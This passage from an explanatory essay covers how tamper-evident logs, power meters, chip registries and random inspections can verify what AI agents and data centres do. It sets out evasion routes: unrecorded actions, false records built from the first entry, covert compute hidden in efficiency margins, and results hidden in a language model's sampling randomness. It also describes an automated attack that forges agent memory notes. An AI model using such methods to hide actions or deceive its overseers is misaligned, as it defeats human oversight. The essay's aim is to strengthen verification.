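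The test also left out the hardest case, in which an intruder takes over while an agent is partway through a batch. Its 10,000 entries exactly filled 100 trees, so every entry was under a finished root. In that harder case, at one action a second, up to 100 seconds of entries would have no published root, and the intruder could delete them. Bindschaedler and colleagues state that detecting such deletions requires copies on another machine. An operator could also leave more entries exposed by publishing roots late, so somebody has to watch for delays.

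The paper explicitly excludes completeness from the system's goals. If an agent acts through a route that bypasses the recorder, the log has no entry for that action and no sign that one is missing. The paper suggests running the recorder in a protected part of the processor that can prove to outsiders which software it is running, but does not implement this, and an agent might still find a route around it.

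In *NovaFabric*, Seyedkazemi Ardebili (2026) measured how completely a similar system kept records. The system captured every expected call to a model and every call through a standard tool interface. But across ten test scenarios it captured only 65 per cent of the kinds of evidence that each scenario should have produced, because it does not yet record some types of event. Calculating that figure required knowing what the record should contain, which an outside verifier usually doesn't know. Seyedkazemi Ardebili also warns that whoever holds the signing key can sign a false record that no later check will detect.

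*Right to History* (Zhang, 2026) claims completeness for the log kept by PunkGo, a program that runs on a user's own computer. Agents can act only through PunkGo, which refuses any action they lack permission for and numbers every entry without gaps. The claim depends on trusting PunkGo and the hardware. Anyone with full control of the computer can stop the program, change its database and rebuild the Merkle tree. On a personal computer, the user normally has that control, so users can learn from the log what their agents did, but it gives other people little reason to believe the users.

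### Actions that leave no entry

Numbering the entries exposes a deletion but not an action that was never recorded, because the party writing the log gives the next number to whatever it records next. A heartbeat, an entry that the recorder must write every minute even if nothing has happened, adds some protection, since switching the recorder off for an hour leaves 60 entries missing. But a party that plans ahead can leave the recorder running and do the forbidden work on a machine without one.

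Brömme notes that a monitor can look for missing events only if an independent source defines which events to expect. In Shavit's proposal, that source is the chip factories. He counted fewer than two dozen in the world that could make suitable chips in 2023. If governments monitor them and register the owner of each chip, they know how many chips should have logs, and a developer can't leave one out without explaining where it went. Hundreds of thousands of chips were already in use when he wrote, many without the necessary security features, and a determined developer could collect those.

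A verifier can also look for totals that don't balance. PunkGo gives each agent a budget and deducts from it for each action, so if an action were missing from the log, the remaining budget would be too low for the actions logged. Its standard settings deduct nothing for reading a file, though, so this check would not reveal that an agent had read something it shouldn't have.

Electricity seems a better measure because every computation uses some, but the operator can change how much a given computation uses. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026), which examines whether a trusted power meter could expose undeclared work, lists the chips' clock speeds, number formats and idle power among the things the operator still controls. Suppose a data centre uses 412 kilowatt-hours in an hour, of which 112 go to cooling and other overheads, and declares work that should take the remaining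 300. If it runs the chips more efficiently and does that work with 240, it can use the other 60 for undeclared work without changing the meter reading. The paper also assumes that the declared work really ran, which a power meter cannot confirm. If it didn't, all 300 are available for undeclared work.

To exploit that margin, the facility has to declare an inefficient setup from the first day and keep to it, because changes in its reported efficiency from month to month would attract attention. An outsider who tests the same chips and finds that they can do the work for 240 will ask where the rest went. A verifier can therefore shrink the margin by measuring what the hardware can do instead of relying on the operator's figures.

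A second recorder outside the party's control is harder to prepare for. The grid company's figures provide a second record to compare with the meter's, and devices that hash a data centre's traffic could provide one for AI training. A developer with a secret run would have to disguise the run's data and results as part of a declared job, so that the traffic matches when the verifier repeats the job. It might hide information in the random choices that a language model makes when it writes text, as the numbers of Simmons's missile silos could have been hidden in the random part of a signature. Or an employee could carry the results out on a disk. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* therefore requires limits on such side channels as well as devices on the main connections.

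Requiring a record before an action can proceed may also prevent unrecorded actions. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes proposals under which chips would begin a large training run only after several parties had signed it cryptographically. This safeguard depends on the chips being tamper-resistant, since a developer who can modify them can skip the signatures.

### False records prepared from the start

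The remedies above mostly catch people who start hiding things after they start recording. A more capable party would design its false record before the first entry. That record would have continuous numbering, regular heartbeats, balanced totals and matching digests, so a verifier who examined only the record would find no fault.

A false record that its keeper has committed to can be exposed only by comparing it with evidence from elsewhere. If each later comparison with an independent source has a 10 per cent chance of exposing the lie, the chance that it survives 22 of them is just under 10 per cent. Without the commitment, the keeper could repair the record after each near miss, and the chance of exposure would not build up over successive comparisons.

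A more intelligent party can improve the chance that a false record passes by predicting how the verifier will compare its records. It might calculate how much cooling water a given electricity reading implies, or train a secret model in a way that produces plausible checkpoints for an innocent one. This is the main reason to doubt tests that look for statistical traces, such as those of Choi and colleagues, who describe their tests as an opening proposal that others should try to break. New measurement methods help the verifier, because a false record from 2026 has to withstand tests that people invent in 2036.

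If inspectors choose chips, silos or training segments by a fair random draw, using dice or a public randomness beacon, even a very intelligent cheat can't predict which ones they will examine and prepare only those. Every item they could draw has to withstand inspection, which under many agreements means obeying the rules for every item. The cheat's best remaining option is to keep the violation outside the set from which inspectors draw, in a tunnel recorded as empty or on chips that no registry lists.

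Surprise inspections are therefore strong evidence about declared places but weak evidence about undeclared ones. Finding undeclared places has to rely on older methods, such as satellite images, purchase records, power lines and informants. These methods don't give as definite an answer as checking a digest does, and a capable party can try to defeat them. But a secret data centre needs land, electricity and hundreds of workers, and skill at forging logs doesn't help hide them.

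### When the AI system is the one reading the record

AI agents can also be victims of false records, because they often rely on notes about their earlier work, and somebody who can write to those notes can mislead them. *Proof-of-Execution Memory* (2026) tested two defences. One, SENTINEL, stopped some forged notes but missed reworded ones. The researchers then built an automated attacker that wrote notes in batches of eight and learned after each attempt whether SENTINEL had caught the note or the agent had not believed it. This attacker succeeded as often against SENTINEL as against no defence, and defeated it on every model with its first batch.

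The other defence ignores the wording and checks each note against what the system executed. No forged note succeeded in 300 trials per model, so the true success rate is below about 1.3 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. The two defences differ in the way handwriting examiners and digests do, since writing more convincingly did not help the attacker against this one.

The check works as long as the attacker can't alter the record of what was executed, but the agent's operator usually can. The operator also supplies the checking software and any published digest the agent might use for comparison. The agent is then like the verifier who received the facility's digest along with the file, and it can't send a colleague to the library to look up the digest in the newspaper.
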